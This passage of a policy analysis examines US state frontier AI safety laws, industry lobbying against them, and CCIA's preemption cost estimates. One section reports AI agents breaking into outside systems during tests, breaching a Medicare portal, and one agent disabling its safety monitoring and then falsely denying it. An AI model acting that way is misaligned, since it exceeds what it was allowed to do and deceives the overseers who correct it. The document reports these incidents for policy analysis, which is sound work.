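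The legislatures also reduced the number of companies with full duties. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version of SB 1047 covered models above 10^26 operations and also some models based on what one could reasonably expect of them, whatever their computing power. That would have been hard to apply, and the final bill used only computing power and cost. SB 53 then reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's bill originally counted a developer's training spending, so it would have reached companies that train large models but sell nothing. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever. The 2026 amendments switched New York to the revenue test. This test protects small firms from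 paperwork, but the danger of a model does not depend on its maker's sales. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

### From preventing harm to publishing a plan

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for critical harm. Before release, they would have had to assess the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The bill would have barred them from releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance each year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement for the attorney general.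 Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training such a model.

The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, kept the protocol, the safeguards and the ban on release but left out the shutdown and cloud computing rules. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also had a yearly audit, whistleblower protections and a clause against contracts that shift liability to users, but the passed text had none of these.

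SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures the model and uses outside evaluators. The developer must follow that framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of risks from its own internal use of the model. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the July draft would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use, whereas the enacted law has them file summaries confidentially. The law does not ban the release of models or impose a general duty of care. All that remains of that duty is a statement in the findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

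A demanding framework therefore binds the company that wrote it more tightly than a vague one does. A company that promises to delay any model that fails a particular test can be fined for breaking that promise, while one that promises to "consider" the test results has made almost no commitment it could break. Publication helps because researchers and journalists can compare frameworks, but the state cannot make a company with a weak framework promise more.

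When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalty by 90 per cent. A first fine of $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with full duties, which earns just over $500 million a year. Unlike California, New York still requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours, and it has an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law.

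According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws share one core template, and the most notable Illinois addition is the outside audit.

### Are the harms speculative?

On 28 August 2024, the day the Assembly passed SB 1047, eight organisations asked Newsom to veto it. They included Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The signatories quoted the bill's clause on weapons of mass destruction and called these harms "theoretical", but described the damage to California's innovation economy as "all too real". They expected burdensome costs and uncertainty about which models the bill covered.

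The first statement was true in the sense that nobody had used a frontier model to cause mass casualties, but that does not make the risk negligible. Regulators ask the operator of a new kind of plant to plan for a serious accident even before one has happened. To compare the risk of catastrophe with the damage to the economy, a legislator would need a probability and a size for each. If an AI catastrophe that did $20 billion of damage had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $20 million a year before counting any deaths. That might be more or less than the bill would cost, but the coalition's published passage contains no estimate of either. The damage to the economy was also a forecast, since the bill had not taken effect.

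The complaint about scope was out of date by August, because the bill no longer included the unclear clause about comparable models and developers know roughly how much computing power they have bought. Some uncertainty remained because a state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, though only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued more generally that Newsom should judge the bill by its text, because popular accounts of it were wrong.

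The word "theoretical" no longer fits one of the harms in these bills, the autonomous cyberattack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

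OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

These events fell far short of a catastrophe as the laws define it. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The events also provide little evidence about biological weapons, the coalition's example in 2024. But they show that a frontier model can break into a system its developer never meant it to reach, with no person directing the attack. It is still unclear how much damage such an attack could do, but that is a narrower doubt than whether one could happen at all.

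They also show what the narrower definitions leave out. SB 53 and the laws that copy it require a company to report a "critical safety incident". The incident must involve death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they probably did not qualify. OpenAI described a closer case in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. It is debatable whether that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

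SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would have required a report within 72 hours if an event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm and involved either a model autonomously doing something no user had asked for or a critical failure of a technical control. A misconfiguration that lets a model with hacking skills operate freely on the internet looks very much like a critical control failure. Companies disclosed these incidents anyway, but a state relying on legally required reports might have heard about few of them.

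### Whose act is it?

Trade associations often argue that people who misuse a model should be held responsible, so laws should regulate harmful uses instead of the model itself. Newsom made part of this argument in his September 2024 veto message. He objected that SB 1047 applied to the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

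CCIA (2026) made this argument with an analogy in comments to a New York Senate committee on 15 January. Kyle Sepe, the association's policy manager for the northeast, wrote that if a mechanic modified an engine and it exploded, the mechanic would be liable, not the engine's maker. He argued that liability should likewise fall on third parties who modify a model or use it in unexpected ways, especially for open models, which anyone can download and alter.

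After the RAISE Act became law, CCIA's Sepe wrote that it "Sets the State Down a Concerning Path" and asked legislators to improve it before considering any other AI bill. He objected that the act held developers liable for what third parties did and that it stopped them from shifting this liability to users by contract.

The bill the legislature passed only partly fits his description. It attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Under that rule, an engine maker would normally not be responsible if a mechanic did something bizarre to the engine, but it would be if it knew any mechanic could easily turn the engine into a bomb and a simple design change would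 have prevented this. The clause on shifting liability was in the earlier print of the bill, not in the one that passed. Two months after Sepe's letter, the amendments also removed the rule about third parties.

Open models are still the hardest case for model-based rules, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot see or stop what others do with them. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by limiting its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But its duty of care extended to derivatives, so a developer would have had to consider foreseeable modifications before release. Phillips-Robins and Singer report a dispute over how the shutdown rule would affect open-source development.

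For the most serious harms, however, a rule against harmful use adds little. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and someone willing to commit it will not be deterred by an AI rule. The developer is best placed to test, before release, whether a model gives expert-level help with such a weapon. The laws all exclude cases where the model only provides information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form.

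Some risks arise without any customer misusing a model. The models that broke out of security tests in 2026 were being run by their own developers. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it require large developers to assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. A law that regulated only what customers do would not cover these risks.

Newsom and the associations had a stronger argument about model size. Phillips-Robins and Singer note critics' fear that a fixed computing threshold would become obsolete, eventually catching routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. SB 1047 would have let an agency revise the threshold each year, but it would still have been based on computing power and cost. SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. The threshold makes it easy for a company to check whether a law applies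 to it, but it gives legislatures at best a rough guess at which models deserve attention.

Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, BSA, CCIA, R Street and others also objected to acting in advance. In May 2025 they wrote to New York's legislative leaders that a primary concern with the RAISE Act was its "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). The description is accurate, since the bill was meant to prevent disasters. Society can let companies release most products and then make the companies pay for any harm. This works less well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer with $600 million in revenue could not pay for $10 billion of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

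### "Unreasonable" and "meaningful"

Both SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act included a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. Trade associations consider the word unworkable. Amy Bos, NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, asked in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (26 May 2026) whether a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe was reasonable.

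A single percentage could not define a reasonable risk, because reasonableness also depends on the severity of the harm and the burden of avoiding it. A 0.01 per cent chance of an event that kills 100 people is an expected loss of a hundredth of a life, while the same chance of an event that kills ten million is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Accepting the second risk to release a product a month earlier would be hard to defend. Courts weigh these factors in ordinary negligence cases without a fixed number. SB 1047 also gave judges some guidance by letting them consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk.

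The associations nonetheless face a real difficulty. A court judging a driver can draw on thousands of earlier crashes, but no one has a record of AI catastrophes, so two honest experts could put the chance of one from the same model at one in 100 and one in a million. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", as it does with many laws. BSA signed the letter against RAISE in May 2025 but told Illinois a year later that it could accept a duty of care for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, perhaps because hiring discrimination has decades of case law.

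Bos told the Illinois House Executive Committee that SB 315 "prohibits deploying models" that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and criticised its definition of a "child safety risk" that causes severe emotional distress. However, the bill the Senate had sent to the House five days earlier contains neither the ban nor the definition. Both may come from an earlier draft or another bill. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the House passed the Senate's text without amending it.

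Another of her criticisms did apply. She asked what "meaningful" human oversight was, and whether a person had to review every decision or every tenth one, and the act doesn't say. But the phrase is part of the description of a catastrophe, and companies don't have to certify that their oversight is meaningful. They have to assess whether a model could, for example, run a cyberattack on its own, and the difference between reviewing every decision and every tenth one will rarely change that assessment. Companies have also had to work with the same phrase in California since January 2026.

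### Where the companies stood

The companies that build frontier models did not always agree on frontier model bills with their trade associations or with each other.

Most of the large developers, like the associations, opposed SB 1047. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with objections in the summer of 2024, and Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to him in August that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including removing penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of these, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. One week later, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice asked Newsom to veto the bill.

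The gap widened over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that a federal standard would be preferable but that AI would advance before Congress acted. OpenAI did not endorse it, and in August had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already met comparable federal or European commitments. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. The California State Assembly (2025) listed Chamber of Progress as opposed and TechNet and CCIA as opposed unless amended in its September committee analysis, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to late amendments. TechNet, which now has Anthropic as a member, was opposing a bill that Anthropic supported. Google appears to have taken no comparable public stand on SB 53.

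New York's RAISE Act divided the industry differently. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored it, told Transformer that he had given the leading AI companies two early drafts and that some offered "very substantive engagement". He said others, particularly venture capital groups in California, had declined to comment on the drafts and then spent money to kill the bill. Transformer found records that support part of his account. American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in the state that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills.

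One objection to the RAISE Act was that it would burden 9,000 start-ups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill's text, replied that none of them would have to do anything. That is very likely right, since the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their models.

Frontier developers also had doubts about RAISE. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the company had no official position on the act but worried about its breadth and its effect on smaller companies. When Hochul signed it in December with an agreement to bring it closer to California's law, Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to comply, both welcomed it as a law about publishing safety plans and asked for federal legislation. A few weeks later CCIA, which has a broader membership, was still criticising the act over liability rules that were about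 to be removed.

### NetChoice's case against the Illinois audit

The Illinois audit was the only large addition to the shared template, and NetChoice focused on it.

1. SB 315 requires large developers to have yearly audits that follow generally accepted standards, carried out by competent auditors.
2. Neither accepted standards nor certified auditors exist for frontier model safety.
3. The bill does nothing to create them before the duty begins in January 2028.
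4. A company cannot comply with a standard that does not exist.
5. Large developers will therefore be unable to comply and will face penalties of up to $3 million.

The bill does call for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but their scope is narrower than Bos implied. The auditor has to determine whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frontier frameworks, which includes publishing a framework and following it. The auditor does not have to certify that a model is safe. If a company promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to have a named executive approve the results, an auditor can check whether the tests took place and whether the executive signed, much as other auditors check whether a bank followed its own procedures. The act also lists what the audit report must include,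 such as material deviations from the law, an assessment of internal controls, the method of the audit and any conflicts of interest, although Bos wrote that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess.

Bos was right that no body licenses auditors of frontier models, but the act requires "demonstrated competence" rather than a licence. This includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay for the audit if the fee does not depend on the result.

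Organisations with that expertise already work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

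These arrangements came more than a year before the Illinois duty begins, which undermines the idea that companies will have no one to hire. But they aren't the audits Illinois will require. OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed with OpenAI, while an Illinois auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary to judge compliance. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities may have little experience auditing a company's controls, and accounting firms with that experience may lack technical staff. A partnership between the two would probably qualify under the act, because an auditor may contract with experts. Four organisations could still be too few if every large developer needs an auditor in the same year.

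Bos's strongest argument is that there are no accepted standards for these audits. Generally accepted standards for financial audits could guide matters such as evidence and independence, but nobody has agreed on how an auditor should judge whether a company has adequately "assessed" the risk that its model will evade control. The act does not tell the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers it, to write audit standards. SB 1047 handled this better by requiring auditors to follow regulations from a state agency, but NetChoice asked Newsom to veto that bill.

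The lack of a standard makes compliance uncertain but not impossible. The act penalises a developer that "fails to have a third party perform an independent audit". A company that hired a competent, independent firm and gave it full access would have a good defence even if experts disagreed about the firm's methods. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The $3 million that Bos cited is the maximum for repeat violations, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

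The date is also less strict than the argument assumes. The act requires a large developer to retain an auditor each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, but it does not require a finished audit on that date. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date, so an auditor who began work then would have very little compliance to examine.

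Bos asked the committee to remove the audit requirement or, failing that, to commission a study of whether the necessary standards and evaluators could exist, and to require audits only once they did. A study would have been reasonable, but making the requirement wait for standards could delay it indefinitely, because companies have little reason to agree on audit standards while nobody requires an audit. The legislature could have kept the 2028 date and told the agency to issue standards during 2027. The committee approved the bill 12–0 on the day of Bos's letter, and the House passed it 110–0 the next day.

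## Regulation presented as the risk

Bos argued against the Illinois audit mostly by describing what a law might do to companies, and trade associations often write about AI bills this way. CCIA's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025) sorts the year's bills into six types and gives each an entry headed "Impact", which describes the impact of the bills rather than of AI. According to these entries, bills on safety testing "could stifle innovation", chatbot bills could have unintended consequences for speech, and watermarking bills often miss the problem because people can easily remove a watermark. Only study groups and task forces get a favourable entry.

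CCIA took the same position in its 2026 landscape report, published on 1 December. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, reports that the association found AI bills in nearly every state with an active session and accepted that they "aim to address legitimate concerns". It warned mainly about broad definitions, complex requirements and wide liability. Megan Stokes, its state policy director, called for "a consistent national approach". In Entman's terms, CCIA presents the laws as the problem, state legislatures as the cause and a national approach as the remedy.

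The associations give four reasons why regulation is itself a risk: state laws differ too much, small firms cannot afford to comply, investment and jobs will go elsewhere, and users will lose tools that help them. Legislators have good reason to ask about all four, because a law can do more harm than the problem it addresses. But each claim is a forecast and needs evidence, as do the predictions of catastrophe that opponents of SB 1047 called "theoretical".

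### The patchwork argument

The associations' commonest complaint is that state laws form a "patchwork". Two documents from 2025 put it most fully. One is a coalition letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many local chambers sent to Senate leaders in June. The other is CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. Together they make this argument:

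1. States are passing many laws that regulate AI.
2. These laws differ, and some conflict.
3. A company that operates nationally must build a version of its product for each state, follow the strictest state everywhere, or leave some states.
4. Each of these choices raises costs and slows the spread of AI.
5. The loss is greater than the good the state laws do.
6. Congress should therefore override the state laws.

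Neither document argues for the fifth step, because neither estimates the harm that state laws prevent.

Counts of state AI bills and laws overstate how many regulate industry. The Chamber's letter mentions more than 1,000 state and local bills, and Wagener counts 1,134 state bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025, using data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Gluck and colleagues found that only about 30 per cent of the 2025 bills in the conference's list set obligations for industry. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, regulated developers or deployers. The rest included budget items and many laws on deepfakes.

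Wagener suggests that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, until adoption slows "to a crawl". Hayden reports that 26 laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies, about one for every two states. But Hayden's data stopped in July, and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 AI laws in all of 2025. Laws in a dozen states can also cause a national company plenty of trouble if those states include California, New York and Texas.

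Laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking another. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave at a panel on 1 December. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. This is a real difficulty, but frontier AI laws mostly differ in strictness. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, though it still has to send a separate report to each state.

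Legislators also copy one another, which limits how far the laws diverge. CCIA's 2025 landscape notes that they "borrow or mimic" other states' ideas. The three frontier laws share a template, and Babwah Brennen found that most of the 14 companion chatbot laws enacted by July 2026 built on California's and New York's. But the laws still differ. Republican-backed chatbot bills are more likely to have strict age verification, and Illinois added an audit to the frontier template. Hayden sees a consensus in the states' shared concerns, but states with the same concern can impose different duties on companies. Texas and Illinois are both concerned about biased hiring software, for example, but only Texas requires proof of intent.

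Associations have also opposed bills that follow a shared template. CCIA opposed Washington's SB 6284 even though it considered the bill a close match for Colorado's law, and NetChoice opposed the Illinois frontier bill. Their position is consistent, since a bad law is worse if fifty states adopt it, but it means that identical state laws would not satisfy the associations unless they also approved of the contents.

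Wagener and the Chamber disagree about what companies do when state laws differ. Wagener imagines a firm certifying one model for California and another for New York. The Chamber's coalition expects companies to build one national product that satisfies the strict states, which would limit what people can buy in states with no rules. Companies may do either, but one that builds a single product avoids the cost of building fifty. Kell (2025) reports in Fortune that Hexagon usually builds to the strictest rules so that it can sell everywhere, but may offer broader AI capabilities in the United States than Europe allows. Boeckem, a Hexagon executive, imagined that such fragmentation "slows the whole industry down".

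### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

Wagener published his estimate on 28 November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. He calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035.

The smaller part of this, $39 billion, would come from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over the decade. CCIA's own research found that AI tools make the workers who use them 15 per cent more productive, and he assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use in these firms by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent productivity gain, and 3 per cent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He expects competition to force contractors to pass the saving on.

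He gives no source for the 20 per cent, and his multiplication works only if it means 20 more workers in every hundred. It could also mean a 20 per cent increase in the number who already use AI. About 26 per cent of US workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, according to a survey cited in a Penn Wharton Budget Model study, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025). A 20 per cent increase on that would add about five workers in every hundred, and the saving would fall to roughly $10 billion. Professional firms probably use AI more than the average employer, so the saving on this reading may be somewhat higher.

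The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener applied Arnon's forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 to the Congressional Budget Office's GDP projection for that year, which gave $659 billion of extra output. He assumed the extra output would grow evenly to that level from 2026, for a total of about $3.2 trillion over ten years. Federal taxes have historically taken 17.3 per cent of output, which would be $561 billion of that total.

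Arnon's 1.5 per cent is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it, but Wagener used it as the difference between an economy with preemption and one without it. His figure is therefore right only if, without preemption, state laws would cancel AI's entire contribution to growth until 2035. He does not argue this, writing instead that adoption "would likely slow significantly" and that most of the domestic benefit would arrive after the ten-year window. Arnon's model does not include state law. He based the speed of adoption on how technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing spread.

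Arnon also made a very preliminary estimate that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. That estimate covers all of AI's effects on the economy, yet it is $161 billion less than the revenue Wagener expects from preemption alone. Deficits and revenue are different measures, and timing explains some of the gap. Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to growth in 2027 and about 0.2 in the early 2030s, while Wagener adds the same 0.15 points every year.

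Applying Wagener's assumption about contractors to the whole economy gives a more consistent estimate. If preemption raised AI use by 20 per cent and the gains rose in proportion, one sixth of AI's $561 billion contribution, or about $94 billion, would depend on preemption. Adding the $39 billion from contracts gives about $133 billion, less than a quarter of the published figure, though this estimate still relies on the unsourced 20 per cent.

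Wagener anticipates criticism by noting that he chose the most cautious of four leading forecasts, Arnon's. The other three forecasters, Goldman Sachs, McKinsey and Vanguard, expect AI to add between $2.9 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year to the economy. AI has improved so quickly since 2025 that Arnon's forecast may well prove too low. But a larger total would not show how much of it state laws put at risk.

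Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also by Wagener, had given a much lower figure.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Extra AI use under uniform rules | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | Goldman Sachs: 0.4 points of growth a year | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 |
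| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | About $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The total more than doubled, even though Wagener had lowered his estimate of how much AI helps each worker, because he changed how he calculated revenue. In May he counted each year's extra growth as a one-off, and in November he let it accumulate, which is the better method. In both versions he attributes all of AI's expected growth to preemption.

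### What compliance costs

Official estimates of a rule's cost are based on the work the rule requires. The most relevant one is the California Privacy Protection Agency's August 2025 *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* on its rules for automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The agency expected the rules to cost 52,326 businesses $4.8 billion over ten years. It estimated that a small business would pay between $6,058 and $38,225 at first and then $16,377 a year.

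These figures are hard to reconcile. The total averages about $92,000 per business, but the annual cost for a small firm would add up to more than $160,000 over ten years. Perhaps many businesses would face only some of the duties. Much of the cost has little to do with AI. Crenshaw of the US Chamber put the projected cost of the rule on algorithms at over half a billion dollars.

If all fifty states imposed rules as expensive as California's, and companies could never reuse their work from one state in another, compliance would cost $240 billion over ten years. That is an overestimate, since California has the largest economy of any state, yet it is only about 7 per cent of the $3.2 trillion in output that Wagener credits to preemption. Nearly all of the $3.2 trillion would therefore have to come from indirect effects, such as vendors delaying products or insurers refusing cover. Wagener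 describes these effects but does not measure them.

Official estimates of the cost of AI legislation may be too low. Rinehart (2025) reviewed several in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. In another version of the article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed. They predicted much higher costs than the official sources, and he inferred that officials systematically underestimate. Agencies do have a motive to play down the cost of their own rules, but chatbots' guesses about how long a task takes are weak evidence that the official estimates are wrong.

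According to AEI, California's fiscal analysis of AB 1018 found that the bill could cost affected state agencies a total of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This estimate, which came from the state's own officials, is one of the better arguments against the bill.

The estimated cost of California's privacy rules also changed considerably. The California Department of Finance (2024) put the cost of the draft at $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* put the agency's forecast at $14 billion over ten years. The agency then revised the rules, and its estimate fell by about two thirds.

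CalChamber's list of costs left out the benefits, which the Department of Finance's letter put at an average of $18.6 billion a year, mostly from less cybercrime. The agency later forecast benefits of $282 billion over ten years, rising from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. A forecast that rises so steeply deserves as much suspicion as Wagener's figure, and it does little to show whether rules on automated decisions are worth their cost.

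The associations are right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms. An annual cost of $16,377 is 1.6 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million and about 0.03 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. The associations' survey evidence is weaker. The Chamber's letter cites the Chamber's own September 2024 report, in which 25 per cent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. Few state AI laws were in force then, so many of those owners must have been worried about something else. Crenshaw reports that 65 per cent of small businesses are concerned about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI rules. That figure measures owners' fears, which lobbying may influence.

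A legislature can exempt small firms without waiting for Congress, and the frontier laws do something close to this with their revenue test. CCIA's 2025 landscape criticised SB 53 for focusing on large developers when small companies can also create powerful models that pose safety risks. The safety concern is reasonable, but acting on it would put more duties on the small companies that Schruers says state laws already burden most.

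### Jobs that leave and tools that disappear

CCIA told New York's leaders that measures like the RAISE Act "would push innovation elsewhere", and warned in its 2025 landscape that any state with overly broad rules could put itself at a competitive disadvantage. But moving to another state usually wouldn't exempt a company, because these laws apply based on where its customers are. Colorado's law protects Colorado residents wherever the software company has its office. To avoid it, a vendor would have to stop serving customers there, which Schruers says some services may do when compliance becomes too difficult.

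Location matters more in some cases, such as the lawsuit against Workday under California's employment law. The job applicants relied on Workday's tools having run in California, so a vendor might reduce its exposure by running its tools in Nevada. The California agency accepted that its rules could divert some business to competitors in other states, but expected the lost revenue to be small. It forecast 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 and 358,000 more jobs in 2037. Both figures include the effects of the cybersecurity audits, so they don't isolate the effect of AI rules on employment.

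The relocation claim is also hard to reconcile with the Chamber's claim that one state's rules end up governing products everywhere. If that is true, a company gains little by moving, and a state gains little by repealing its law.

The argument about lost benefits is easier to check because it concerns particular tools. Brianna January made it most clearly in a letter for Chamber of Progress (2026) to a Maryland committee on 3 March, opposing HB 1250, a chatbot bill that belongs to neither of the two families. Her examples were a maths tutor, a chatbot that explains hospital charges, and one that helps first-generation students compare financial aid offers. She cited a review of 62 studies which found that chatbots generally improve learning, and argued that people who cannot afford a subscription would be the first to lose access.

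Her strongest point was about liability. She said the bill would require operators to "ensure" that a chatbot "does not injure or harm a user", which no software company can guarantee. A company that earns little from a free tutor could sensibly withdraw it under such a rule. A duty of reasonable care would avoid this, although Johnson's association had called that standard too vague in Colorado.

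January's argument about advertising was less convincing. The bill would stop operators from using chat logs to tailor advertisements, and she warned that this "would eliminate free AI services". But operators could still show advertisements not based on users' chats. They would probably earn less and might offer less for free, but the letter gives no figures. She also wrote that the ban did not protect consumers from any identified harm, though someone who asks a chatbot about debt might reasonably object to loan advertisements based on the conversation.

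She also complained that the bill would create a second set of privacy rules, with different definitions of consent, five months after Maryland's general privacy law took effect. Maryland could remove this patchwork within the state by using the existing definitions.

### One national rule

The patchwork argument leads to a call for federal preemption, which the associations and their allies have sought in several forms. The Chamber's coalition wanted a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules, during which Congress could adopt its own rules "as necessary". Companies would have had a single standard only if Congress wrote one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

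Supporters then turned to the defence bill. The National Conference of State Legislatures, led by an Illinois representative and a Montana senator, answered that the best path was "partnership, not preemption", as S&P Global (2025) reported. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed a new Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and, as Broadband Breakfast reported, made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had already objected that "only Congress can actually enact" a national standard. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard".

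States kept passing AI laws, but at a slightly slower pace. Babwah Brennen counted 109 new ones by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. He thinks federal pressure may explain part of the drop. That pressure may also have steered legislators towards child safety, which the order said the federal government should not preempt.

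In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted certain state laws on AI development for three years. Goodwin (2026) noted that the draft would leave much of the patchwork of state laws intact. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on those developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

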